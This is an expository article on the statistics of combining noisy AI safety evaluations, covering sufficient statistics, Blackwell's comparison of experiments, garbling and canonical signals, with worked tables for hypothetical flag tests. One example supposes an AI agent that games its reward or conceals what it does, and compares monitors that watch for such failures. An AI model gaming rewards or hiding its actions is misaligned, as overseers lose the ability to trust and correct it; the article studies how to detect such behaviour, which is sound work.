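# Combining independent noisy evaluations of AI models into a sufficient statistic

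## What does a noisy test tell us about an AI model?

An evaluation of an AI model tests for a property that nobody can observe directly, such as whether the model would deceive its supervisors or help a user make a weapon. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run many evaluations before a model's release. Some are sets of questions with known answers, and in others a human expert or a second AI model grades the first model's output. With any of them, a dangerous model can pass, a harmless one can fail, and the same model can score differently on two runs of the same test. Whoever decides about release therefore has to work out how much the results prove together. The mathematics for this dates from 1922, when the statistician R. A. Fisher defined what it means for a summary of data to lose no relevant information, and the early 1950s, when David Blackwell worked out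 when one experiment is more informative than another.

### A test as a table

The *state* of the model is the unknown property. In the simplest case it has two values, safe and unsafe, though the theory allows more. A *test* is any evaluation of the model, and its *signal* is the result it returns, such as a flag, a score or a whole transcript. For statistical purposes, a test is a table of probabilities with one column for each state and one row for each possible signal. A perfect test has only ones and zeros in its table, while a worthless test has two identical columns because each signal is equally likely in both states.

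Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and we have three tests, A, B and C, each of which either flags a model or does not.

| Test | Signal | Probability if unsafe | Probability if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | flag | 80% | 10% |
| A | no flag | 20% | 90% |
| B | flag | 60% | 5% |
| B | no flag | 40% | 95% |
| C | flag | 70% | 30% |
| C | no flag | 30% | 70% |

A test's *detection rate*, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of unsafe models that it flags. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe models that it flags. The medical term specificity means one minus the false-alarm rate.

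Rates like these can arise from chance alone. Suppose test A gives a model fifty prompts and flags it if five or more of its answers are harmful. Suppose also that safe models answer harmfully 5% of the time and unsafe models 13% of the time. By the binomial formula, the test then flags about 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Even a correctly run test makes these errors, because a safe model can happen to give five or more harmful answers and an unsafe model can happen to give fewer. Real tests have this kind of error and several others.

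### Where the noise comes from

Language models usually produce an answer by drawing each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the resulting variation prediction noise. He separates it from data noise, which comes from having picked one set of questions out of the many that would have served as well. The two add up exactly:

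total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The total random error is large on small tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half has a standard error (the typical size of the random error in its score) of about 4 percentage points. Two such models must differ by about 11 points for a simple comparison to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing them question by question, and averaging over many answers to each question, lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

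Wang sampled about 1,000 answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In comparisons between pairs of models, the standard error from the sampled answers was typically more than twice that from the choice of questions. It was about six times as large on a set of 500 software tasks, for two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total error in that case to roughly a quarter of its size. These ratios would be lower for an evaluation of a single model, such as a test of whether it is safe. The same questions tend to be hard for two similar models, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels the effect of question difficulty. This cancellation doesn't occur with a single model, so the choice of questions accounts for more of the error. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and he leaves open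 whether the pattern holds for other kinds of evaluation.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of its output, reduces the noise in its test scores less than one might expect. On a code-reasoning test, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same. At temperature zero, the model should always pick its most probable next word. In tests of agents, which use tools and act over many steps, some randomness remains even at this setting because the software that runs the model and the environment it acts in are not fully repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports a standard deviation between runs of more than 1.5 points at temperature zero. Scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen.

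Whether data noise matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. A safety evaluator nearly always wants to know generalized accuracy, because the public will use prompts that aren't in the test. The report also shows that tests with equal scores can differ in their noise. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent across runs of the same question and varied more between questions. The reverse was true for the arguments. Adding questions would therefore do most to reduce the noise in the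 table score, while adding runs per question would do most for the argument score.

Grading adds a third source of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat an AI judge as a small test in its own right, with a probability q₁ of accepting a correct answer and q₀ of rejecting an incorrect one. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the share that the judge accepts is on average

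(q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

If a test marks right answers as right with probability q₁ = 0.9 and wrong answers as wrong with probability q₀ = 0.7, a model that is right half the time scores 60% on average, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. Adding more questions reduces the random variation in these scores but doesn't bring their averages closer to the models' true accuracy.

Such errors are common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 308 apparent failures of a leading model on six physics benchmarks. They traced 194 to a defective question or reference answer and 95 to the grader, leaving 19 real mistakes by the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. An automatic grader gave no credit, although the two expressions are equal. The physicists reviewed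 only apparent failures, so their count does not show how often graders accept wrong answers, which may be the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

Safety benchmarks may be in worse shape than physics ones. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran an AI auditor over 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major defects in 25.7% of all tasks and in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, where about half of the problems were in the grading. The auditor is also a noisy test, so the 42.2% is a rough estimate. The auditor found 14 of 21 defects that one benchmark's maintainers had independently fixed, and when the researchers reviewed 11 of its other findings by hand, they confirmed about three quarters.

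Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, and additional questions reduce the error from the choice of questions. Neither corrects a judge that prefers longer answers, or whichever answer comes first. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) points out that such a judge can be highly reliable, meaning that it agrees with itself every time, and still be wrong. But a constant bias need not spoil the inference from signal to state, because the table for a test covers everything that happens between the model and the final signal, including the grader's biases. If the evaluator knows the true entries, they already account for the bias. The inference can go wrong when the evaluator takes the entries from somewhere else or assumes a perfect grader.

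### From a flag to a probability

Test A flags an unsafe model with probability 80%. The evaluator needs the probability that a flagged model is unsafe, which also depends on how common unsafe models are. If 100 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, test A flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 170 flagged models, 80 are unsafe, or about 47%.

Bayes' rule puts this calculation in general form. The *prior* is the probability of a state before the test, and the *posterior* is its probability once the signal is in. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is its probability in one state divided by its probability in the other, here unsafe over safe. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

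posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that a model is unsafe are 1 to 9. A flag from A has a likelihood ratio of 80% / 10% = 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 9, which is again a probability of 8/17, or about 47%. The same calculation gives the posterior probability for any single signal in the example.

| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds of unsafe | Posterior probability |
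|---|---|---|---|
| Flag from A | 8 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| No flag from A | 0.22 | 2 to 81 | 2.4% |
| Flag from B | 12 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| No flag from B | 0.42 | 8 to 171 | 4.5% |
| Flag from C | 2.3 | 7 to 27 | 21% |
| No flag from C | 0.43 | 1 to 21 | 4.5% |

Test B misses more unsafe models than test A does, but a flag from B is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe, because B rarely flags safe models. A clean result from A is more reassuring than one from B. Which test an evaluator should prefer depends on the consequences of the decision.

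Even an excellent test can leave a positive result uncertain when the prior is low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example from content moderation in which one item in a thousand breaks the rules. An AI labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one innocent item in a thousand has a likelihood ratio of 900. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 900 to 999, so about half of all flags are false.

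For a new AI model, the prior is probably the least certain number in the calculation, since nobody has many comparable models whose true state is known. This is a good reason to report likelihood ratios, because two people who disagree about the prior can each multiply their own odds by the same ratio. A test's error rates also carry over to new populations better than posteriors do. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with fixed error rates and changed the share of correct answers between the calibration data and the test data. Estimates that reused posterior probabilities from the calibration data became biased, while an estimate based on the judge's error rates did not.

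### Which summaries keep everything?

A test may return fifty transcripts, and a decision-maker wants one number. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the signals that keeps everything they reveal about the state. In Fisher's definition, which the MIT lecture notes *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003) reproduce, no other statistic from the same sample "provides any additional information" about the unknown quantity. The *factorisation criterion* is the practical way to check. A summary T is sufficient exactly when one can write the probability of the full data x as a product of two factors,

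P(x | state) = g(T(x), state) × h(x)

where the first factor involves the data only through T and the second does not involve the state at all.

Coin tossing is the standard example. A coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four, and someone tosses it n times. If p is the chance of heads, any particular sequence with k heads has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This probability depends on the state through p and on the data only through k, so the number of heads is sufficient (h is 1). Four heads in five tosses favour the weighted coin by 81 to 32, or about 2.5 to 1, whenever the one tail came. Given the number of heads, every order is equally likely with either coin.

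When there are only two states, the likelihood ratio of the data is a sufficient statistic, as the same notes derive from the criterion. If the two states are "safe" and "unsafe", this one number keeps all the evidence in the transcripts about which state the model is in, no matter how long the transcripts are.

A flag is usually not a sufficient statistic. In the fifty-prompt version of test A, each answer is like a toss of a coin whose bias depends on the state, so the count of harmful answers is sufficient. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3 for five harmful answers and more than 400 for ten. If one model in ten is unsafe, the posterior probability that the model is unsafe is about 20% after five harmful answers and 98% after ten. Test A reports both counts as the same flag, which gives a posterior of 47%. Reducing the count to a flag is a simple case of garbling, a transformation of the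 signal that does not depend on the state and so can lose information about it but not add any.

An average score can lose information in a similar way. In the Rasch model, from educational testing, every question has a difficulty, every test-taker has an ability, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two. Truong and Koyejo use the factorisation criterion to prove that the number of right answers is then sufficient for ability, so knowing which questions were answered correctly adds no information about it. If some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do, the plain total loses information and a weighted total would do better. The Rasch model also implies that success on any one question should go with success on the rest, which gives a way to check for faulty questions. Truong and colleagues looked for violations in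 nine benchmarks, and in the best case human experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions.

The coin and the Rasch model both rely on multiplying probabilities, and that step needs an assumption. Two signals a and b are *conditionally independent* if, once the state is known, the result of one says nothing about the result of the other:

P(a, b | state) = P(a | state) × P(b | state)

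If tests A, B and C satisfy this condition, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. Tests that share prompts or a grader may not satisfy it, and multiplying their ratios can then overstate the evidence.

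## When is one test better than another for every purpose?

An evaluator who can run only one of tests A, B and C could work out the losses each would lead to in the decision at hand. But test designers often do not know who will use the results, or for what, so it is useful to know whether one test is better than another for every decision. According to Blackwell's theory, test P is at least as good as test Q for every purpose if and only if someone can imitate Q by adding noise to P's signal.

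### Adding noise to a signal

Test A flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while test C flags 70% and 30%. An evaluator who has run A can produce a signal with C's error rates without running C. If A flags the model, the evaluator reports a flag with probability 0.814. If A does not flag it, the evaluator still reports a flag with probability 0.243. The reports then contain flags at these rates:

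unsafe models: 0.8 × 0.814 + 0.2 × 0.243 = 0.70

safe models: 0.1 × 0.814 + 0.9 × 0.243 = 0.30

These are C's rates, so C is a *garbling* of A. In general, Q is a garbling of P if some table M turns P's table into Q's by matrix multiplection:

Q = M × P, or entry by entry, Q(y | state) = Σₓ M(y | x) × P(x | state)

Here M(y | x) is the probability of reporting y after seeing x. For A and C, M is this table:

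| | A flagged | A did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Report a flag | 0.814 | 0.243 |
| Report no flag | 0.186 | 0.757 |

M is a *stochastic matrix*, meaning that no entry is negative and each column sums to one. (Many authors transpose the tables, so that the rows sum to one.) The same M applies in every state, because the person who adds the noise does not know the state.

For two tests with two results each, finding M means solving two equations for two unknowns. Reproducing B from A would require flagging with probability 0.757 when A flags and −0.029 when it does not. Reproducing A from B would require probabilities of 1.309 when B flags and 0.036 when it does not. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so neither test is a garbling of the other.

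Many routine steps in an evaluation are garblings, such as rounding a score or replacing a transcript with a summary. An AI judge that sees only the transcript also garbles it, however good the judge is.

C may be a separate test with its own prompts, and it is a garbling of A only in the sense that adding noise to A would give the same table. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) point out that this relation does not determine how the two signals are related on the same model. If C's signal was made from A's, C adds nothing to A. If C is conditionally independent of A, a flag from both has a likelihood ratio of 8 × 2.33, or about 19, compared with 8 for a flag from A alone. So a test can be worth running alongside a better one, even if replacing the better test with it would be worse for every purpose.

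### Blackwell's theorem

Suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs 10 units and withholding a safe one costs 1. An evaluator who withholds exactly the models that A flags has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 if the model is unsafe and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if it is safe. Every rule for acting on A's signal gives such a pair of losses, and together the rules, including ones that involve tossing a coin, give the set of losses attainable with A. Blackwell's theorem is that three conditions on tests P and Q are equivalent:

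1. Q is a garbling of P.
2. In every decision problem, any losses attainable with Q are attainable with P.
3. Every Bayesian decision maker, whatever the prior and the payoffs, expects to do at least as well with P as with Q.

When they hold, P is at least as informative as Q in the *Blackwell order*.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose Q is a garbling of P. Someone with P can add the noise to P's signal to imitate Q's, then follow any rule that could be used with Q. In each state, the imitation has the same probabilities as Q's real signal, so the rule takes each action with the same probability and has the same expected loss. Any expected losses attainable with Q are therefore attainable with P. A Bayesian decision maker minimizes the average of these losses across states, weighted by the prior, so the minimum with P is no higher than the minimum with Q.

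The converse is harder, because it has to produce a garbling from the bare fact that nobody prefers Q. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* has a short proof. Suppose Q is not a garbling of P, and consider all the tables that one can make by garbling P into a test with Q's list of signals. A mixture of two such tables is another one, so they form a convex set, and Q's table lies outside it. A theorem of geometry then gives a flat surface with Q's table on one side and the whole set on the other. In numbers, there is a weight v(y, state) for each entry such that

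Σ v(y, state) × Q(y | state)

is larger than the same sum for any garbling of P. Now treat the weights as payoffs. The decision maker has to name one of Q's signals and receives v(y, state) for naming y. With equal priors, someone who has Q and names the signal that comes up earns the larger sum, divided by the number of states. Any strategy for someone with P turns P's signals into names, which is a garbling of P, and so earns less. There is therefore at least one decision in which Q is the better test.

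The second of the three conditions is the oldest. H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman proposed comparing experiments by their attainable losses, and *Weighted Garbling* (2024) cites their 1949 RAND memorandum, *Reconnaissance in Game Theory*. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, introduced the comparison by garbling. He proved that his condition implies theirs for any number of states and that theirs implies his for two states, but he could not settle whether theirs implies his for more than two. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved that it does for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

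The result is also known as the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem. Fritz, Gonda and colleagues (2020), in *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability*, extend it to infinitely many states, where the noise that turns one test into the other may have to depend on the prior. With finitely many states, as in the examples here, the same noise works for every prior.

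### Two checks for two states

When the only states are safe and unsafe, an evaluator can compare error rates instead of searching for M. P is at least as informative as Q exactly when P can match or beat Q's detection rate at every false-alarm rate. An evaluator can lower a test's false-alarm rate by ignoring some of its flags at random, or raise its detection rate by also flagging some of the cleared models at random. For example, flagging a random 22% of the models that A clears raises its false-alarm rate from 10% to 30% and its detection rate from 80% to 84.4%.

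| Highest detection rate with | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | 84.4% |
| B | 60% | 62.1% | 70.5% |
| C | 11.7% | 23.3% | 70% |

A and B are both better than C throughout, though B is only slightly better at 30%, so C is a garbling of each. A is better than B in some places and worse in others, so the two are incomparable.

The other check uses posteriors. Starting from equal priors, the tests lead to these probabilities that a model is unsafe:

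| Test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88.9% | 18.2% |
| B | 92.3% | 29.6% |
| C | 70% | 30% |

Adding noise pulls posteriors together. If C's signal is A's with noise added, then when C flags, A's result was a flag with probability 0.733 and clean with probability 0.267. The posterior after a flag from C is the weighted average of A's two posteriors, 0.733 × 88.9% + 0.267 × 18.2% = 70%. Conversely, splitting each of C's posteriors into a higher and a lower value with the same average gives A's posteriors. The distribution of A's posteriors is therefore a *mean-preserving spread* of C's, which for any number of states is equivalent to C being a garbling of A.

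Blackwell showed that when two tests have two results each, one is better for every purpose exactly when its range of posteriors contains the other's. A's posteriors run from 18.2% to 88.9% and C's from 30% to 70%, so A is better than C for every purpose. B is too, because its range also contains C's. A's and B's ranges overlap, but neither contains the other, so neither of those two tests is better than the other for every purpose.

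Blackwell used this check to settle a question of survey design. Suppose 10% of a population have trait H and 40% have trait S, and that 4% have both if the traits are unrelated and 8% if they are linked. To find out which is true, a surveyor could sample from one of four groups: people with H, people without H, people with S, or people without S, and ask about the other trait. The share of people with H who also have S is 40% if the traits are unrelated and 80% if they are linked, while the share of people with S who also have H is only 10% or 20%. Sampling people with H gives the widest range of posteriors, so it is the best choice whatever the surveyor will use the answer for. Blackwell proved that the rarest of the four groups is always the best one to sample.

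Tests with more than two results need a finer comparison than the range. Let F(t) be the probability that a test leads to a posterior of at most t, and compute the area under F from zero to t. P is at least as informative as Q exactly when P's area is at least as large as Q's at every t. Blackwell's proof for two states spreads out Q's posteriors in steps, each of which makes the two areas equal at one more value of t. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with code, explains why comparing areas works. Each t represents a choice between two actions, where the decision maker switches actions when the posterior passes t. For A and B, the areas cross at t = 80%. A is better for people who would act on a lower probability than that, and B is better for everyone else.

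The check assumes that the posteriors are correct. Probabilities reported by a test or a person may first need recalibrating, so that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) studies probability judgments that people make with help from AI. It recalibrates each person's judgments in each phase of the experiment before checking whether the later judgments are a mean-preserving spread of the earlier ones.

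### One decision for each test

Two release decisions show why neither A nor B is better for every purpose. As before, one model in ten is unsafe. Withholding a safe model costs 1 unit, and the cost of releasing an unsafe one differs between the two decisions. The table gives the lowest expected total cost for 1,000 models with each test.

| Cost of releasing an unsafe model | No test | A | B | C |
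|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| 10 | 900 | 290 | 445 | 570 |
| 30 | 900 | 690 | 900 | 900 |

If both mistakes carry a loss of 1, an evaluator should withhold a model only when it is more likely than not to be unsafe. A model flagged by A has a 47% probability of being unsafe, so the evaluator would release every model whatever A's result, and A is useless. A flag from B gives 57%, which is enough to withhold the model. If releasing an unsafe model carries a loss of 30, the evaluator should release a model only when its probability of being unsafe is below 1/31, or 3.2%. That probability is 2.4% after a clean result from A but 4.5% after one from B, so the evaluator would withhold every model whatever B's result, and B is now useless. C never does better than A or B in any row, and by Blackwell's theorem this holds for any choice of losses.

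In release decisions of this kind, A is at least as good as B whenever the prior odds that a model is unsafe, multiplied by the loss from releasing an unsafe model, exceed 1/4. If one model in ten is unsafe, a loss above 2.25 is enough, and if one in a thousand is unsafe, the loss has to be about 250. Someone with rough estimates of the losses and the prior can therefore choose easily between A and B, even though no ranking holds for everyone.

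Two flags can be incomparable even when they come from the same test. In the fifty-prompt version of test A, the cut-off for a flag is five harmful answers. If the cut-off is six instead, the test flags 64.6% of unsafe models and 3.8% of safe ones. Neither flag is a garbling of the other, but both are garblings of the number of harmful answers. That number is also more informative than B, since the flag with a cut-off of six has lower error rates of both kinds than B. An evaluator who publishes the number lets each user choose a cut-off, and doesn't have to choose between flags when neither is better for every purpose.

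### Why most pairs are incomparable

With two states and two results per test, comparable pairs are common. If two tests have detection and false-alarm rates drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability that one test is a garbling of the other is 2/3. Each possible test is a point in a square, with the false-alarm rate on one axis and the detection rate on the other. The garblings of a given test fill a parallelogram whose area is the difference between that test's two rates. This difference is 1/3 on average, so each test has a 1/3 chance of being a garbling of the other, which gives 2/3 in total.

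With a third state, two tests drawn at random are almost never comparable. A two-result test now has three flag rates, one per state, so it is a point in a cube, but its garblings still form a flat parallelogram, which has no volume. Blackwell gives the example of a test that flags with probability 0%, 50% and 100% in the three states. Any garbling of this test has a middle rate exactly halfway between the other two, so a test with rates of 30%, 50% and 70% is a garbling of it, but one with rates of 30%, 51% and 70% is not. Such a small change can matter only slightly to anyone's decision, but the Blackwell order does not depend on how large an advantage is.

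Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, measure that size when there are two states. Their *informativeness gap* is the largest advantage one test has over another in any decision where no action's payoff differs by more than one unit between the states. For calibrated posteriors, it equals twice the largest difference between the areas used in the check above. With equal priors, the gap is 0.126 for A over B and 0.022 for B over A, so someone who had to choose a test without knowing the decision could reasonably take A. Feng and colleagues also extend the measure to miscalibrated predictions and try it on language models that forecast the weather and the price of Bitcoin.

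Ranking tests by a single number, such as mutual information, always gives an answer, but it can be wrong for a particular user. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the state, measured in bits. From equal priors it is 0.40 bits for A, 0.28 for B and 0.12 for C. If P is at least as informative as Q in Blackwell's sense, it has at least as much mutual information. The converse is false, since A has more mutual information than B but is useless when both mistakes are equally bad. QuantEcon gives an example of two tests that have equal mutual information but that decision makers rank differently. One sometimes proves that the first state holds, and the other sometimes proves that the second does. Channel capacity, the most information a noisy channel can carry per use, has the same drawback, and *Unique Information Through the Lens of Channel Ordering* calls a ranking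 based on it "often too coarse to be useful in practice".

A different remedy is to leave out decisions that nobody faces. Suppose a model's danger has four equally likely levels, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A *wide* test returns the level plus an error drawn evenly from −1/2 to 1/2, and a *narrow* test has errors drawn evenly from −1/3 to 1/3. Neither test is better for every decision, even though the narrow one has smaller errors on average. Showing this is an exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. Consider a bet that wins 1 unit if the level is 0 or 2/3 and loses 1 unit if it is 1/3 or 1. Someone who may decline the bet can expect to win 1/8 with the narrow test and 1/6 with the wide one. The narrow test usually leaves two neighbouring levels possible, one winning and one losing, so the bet is worth nothing. The wide test sometimes leaves 0, 1/3 and 2/3 possible, and two of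 those win.

No sensible release policy looks like this bet. In *Comparing Location Experiments* (1988), the statistician Erich Lehmann considered only *monotone* problems, in which a higher state always favours a higher action, such as stricter safeguards for a more dangerous model. He also assumed that a higher score is always evidence for a higher state. His criterion takes a score y on the wide test and finds, for each state, the score on the narrow test at the same percentile in that state. Here that score is 2y/3 + state/3. Because it rises with the state, the narrow test is at least as good in every monotone problem.

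Lehmann's comparison ranks many pairs of tests that Blackwell's does not, but A and B are not one of those pairs. With only two states, every decision is monotone once we discard the actions that are never best and order the rest.

### More than two states

Evaluators often need more than two states, because a model may be dangerous in one way but not in another. Comparing tests on two states at a time can then fail to show whether one test is better for every purpose. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives a pair of tests, here called D and E, for which this happens. In this example, an AI agent either works honestly or misbehaves in one of two ways, for example by gaming its reward or by concealing what it does.

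| Probability of a flag | Honest | Misbehaviour 1 | Misbehaviour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| E | 50% | 60% | 26.7% |

E is a garbling of D for any two of these states, but not for all three together. Suppose the states are equally likely, letting an honest agent continue is worth 2 units, and auditing a misbehaving one is worth 1. The best rule yields 0.67 units on average with D and 0.71 with E. D is good at telling the two kinds of misbehaviour apart, but this doesn't help in deciding whether to audit. A flag from D makes one kind more likely and the other less likely by the same amount, so the total probability of misbehaviour stays at two thirds whatever the result.

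Liu also proves a simple criterion for the case in which the supposedly better test, P, has as many signals as there are states. One state, such as honest behaviour, serves as the reference. Each signal has a likelihood ratio for every other state, which is its probability in that state divided by its probability in the reference state. With three states, each signal has two likelihood ratios, which are its coordinates in a plane. P's three signals are the corners of a triangle, unless they lie on one line. Q is a garbling of P if and only if all of Q's signals lie inside this triangle or on its edge. With four states the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the general term for these shapes is a *simplex*. With two states the simplex is a line segment, and the criterion is the comparison of ranges used for A, B and C.

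The criterion can also be put in terms of weights. Any point in the plane is a weighted sum of the triangle's corners, with weights that add up to one. These weights are its *barycentric coordinates*, and the point is outside the triangle exactly when one of them is negative. If someone makes Q's signal y by adding noise to P, the weight on a corner is the probability, in the reference state, that P returned that corner's signal given that the noisy report is y. A negative weight would be a negative probability, so no garbling exists. When all the weights are positive or zero, they determine the noise:

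M(y | x) = weight of x in y × Q(y | reference state) / P(x | reference state)

Liu uses the criterion to show that a monitor can be weaker than another at every diagnosis without being a garbling of it. Two monitors, F and G, watch for two kinds of failure. When failure 1 occurs, F recognises it with probability 40% and G with probability 39%. For failure 2, the probabilities are 80% and 10%. When a monitor recognises nothing, it picks its report at random, choosing "no failure" with probability 10% and each failure with probability 45%.

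| Monitor | Report | No failure | Failure 1 | Failure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | none | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| F | failure 1 | 45% | 67% | 9% |
| F | failure 2 | 45% | 27% | 89% |
| G | none | 10% | 6.1% | 9% |
| G | failure 1 | 45% | 66.5% | 40.5% |
| G | failure 2 | 45% | 27.5% | 50.5% |

To imitate G's report of failure 1, someone with F would need a weight of 0.986 on F's report of failure 1 and 0.394 on its report of failure 2. These add up to 1.38, but all the weights must total 1, so the weight on "none" would have to be −0.38. Weights can't be negative, so G is not a garbling of F. Liu calls this limit a capacity constraint: either diagnosis would be easy to weaken alone, but weakening both draws on the same limited signals. The problem would not arise if G were weaker than F by the same proportion on both failures.

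There must then be a decision for which G is the better monitor. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and stepping in gains 2 units under failure 1, gains 1 under failure 2 and loses 3.2 if nothing is wrong. With F, stepping in has a negative expected value after every report, so F is worthless for this decision. With G, stepping in after a report of failure 1 gains an average of about 0.1 units per case. The two monitors report failure 1 equally often when nothing is wrong and almost equally often when failure 1 has occurred, but G also reports it in 40.5% of cases of failure 2, against 9% for F. G is therefore more useful for deciding whether to step in, even though it is worse at identifying which failure has occurred.

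## How do several independent tests reduce to one canonical signal?

Tests A, B and C all return a flag or no flag. Real evaluations are more likely to return a mix of results, such as a percentage, an expert's grade and a folder of transcripts, and combining these requires a common scale. Blackwell's scale is the probability of each state given the result, starting from equal probabilities for all states. Any test result can be converted to this scale without losing information about the state. If the tests are conditionally independent given the state, they can be combined by multiplying their probabilities for each state and rescaling the products to sum to 1.

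### One scale for every result

If there are N states and a test returns x, the *canonical signal* is the list of N numbers

pᵢ = P(x | state i) / [P(x | state 1) + … + P(x | state N)]

This is Bayes' rule with equal priors, which gave an 88.9% probability that the model is unsafe after a flag from A and 70% after a flag from C. Five harmful answers in the fifty-prompt version of test A give 69%. Those five answers and a flag from C are almost interchangeable in any decision that depends only on whether the model is safe, even though they are very different findings.

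The equal priors are a convention and don't require anyone to believe that half of all models are unsafe. Someone with a different prior can multiply each number by the prior probability of its state, then rescale the products to sum to one. If one model in ten is unsafe, a flag from A gives 0.889 × 0.1 = 0.089 for unsafe and 0.111 × 0.9 = 0.100 for safe, which rescales to a 47% probability that the model is unsafe.

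Different results can have the same canonical signal. Suppose A's flags come in two colours. A gives red flags to 50% of unsafe models and 6.25% of safe ones, and amber flags to 30% and 3.75%. Both colours have a likelihood ratio of 8, so both have a canonical signal of 88.9%. Among both safe and unsafe models, 62.5% of flags are red, so the colour of a flag gives no further evidence about the state, and the canonical signal omits it.

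The factorisation criterion shows that the canonical signal is sufficient. Rearranging the definition gives

P(x | state i) = pᵢ × [P(x | state 1) + … + P(x | state N)]

The first factor depends on the result only through the canonical signal, and the sum in brackets is the same for every state, so the canonical signal is sufficient. No sufficient statistic compresses the data further. Any other sufficient statistic T determines the canonical signal, because the factor h(x) cancels from the fraction and leaves only g(T, state).

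Blackwell calls the test that reports only the canonical signal the *standard experiment*. His theorem 3 is that a test and its standard experiment make exactly the same expected losses attainable in every decision problem. Half of this is immediate, since anyone with the raw result can compute the canonical signal and act on that. For the other half, take all the results that share one canonical signal. By the equation above, their probabilities relative to one another are the same in every state. Someone who has kept the canonical signal but lost the raw result can therefore draw a substitute at random from these results, in the right proportions, and follow any rule that was meant for raw results. In each state the substitute has the same distribution as a real result, so the expected losses are the same. (Blackwell averages the losses over these results instead of drawing one, which comes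 to the same thing.)

A test's standard experiment can be described by how often each canonical signal would occur if half of all models were unsafe. For A, the signal would be 8/9 for unsafe 45% of the time and 2/11 the other 55%. The average is 1/2, as it must be for any test with two states. These values and their frequencies determine the whole table for A. For example, the detection rate is 2 × 8/9 × 45% = 80% and the false-alarm rate is 2 × 1/9 × 45% = 10%. Conversely, Blackwell notes that any distribution of canonical signals with the right average belongs to some test. The comparisons of posteriors in Blackwell's theory work for tests of any format because every test, whether it has two results or a million, becomes a distribution over the same set of probabilities.

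The N numbers add up to one, so only N − 1 of them are free. With two states, the signal is a single number p, the probability that the model is unsafe, which is equivalent to the likelihood ratio p / (1 − p) or its logarithm.

### Multiplying signals and adding logarithms

Suppose two conditionally independent tests return x and y, with canonical signals p and q. The probability of getting both results in state i is P(x | state i) × P(y | state i). Each of these factors is a canonical number times a sum that is the same in every state, and the sums cancel in the rescaling. The canonical signal for the pair is

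rᵢ = pᵢqᵢ / (p₁q₁ + … + p_N q_N)

To combine the two signals, we multiply the lists entry by entry and divide each product by the sum of the products. If A flags a model and B does not, the products are 0.889 × 0.296 = 0.263 for unsafe and 0.111 × 0.704 = 0.078 for safe, so the combined signal is 77% for unsafe. We can add further tests in the same way, in any order.

The rule works only for probabilities that start from a prior of one half. Suppose three evaluators each start from a prior of one in ten, run one test each and all see a flag. They report 47%, 57% and 21%. Multiplying the odds behind these reports gives a probability of about 24%, but the correct answer is 96%. The product counts the prior three times, and dividing by the prior odds twice corrects this. Canonical signals start from prior odds of one, so they don't need this correction.

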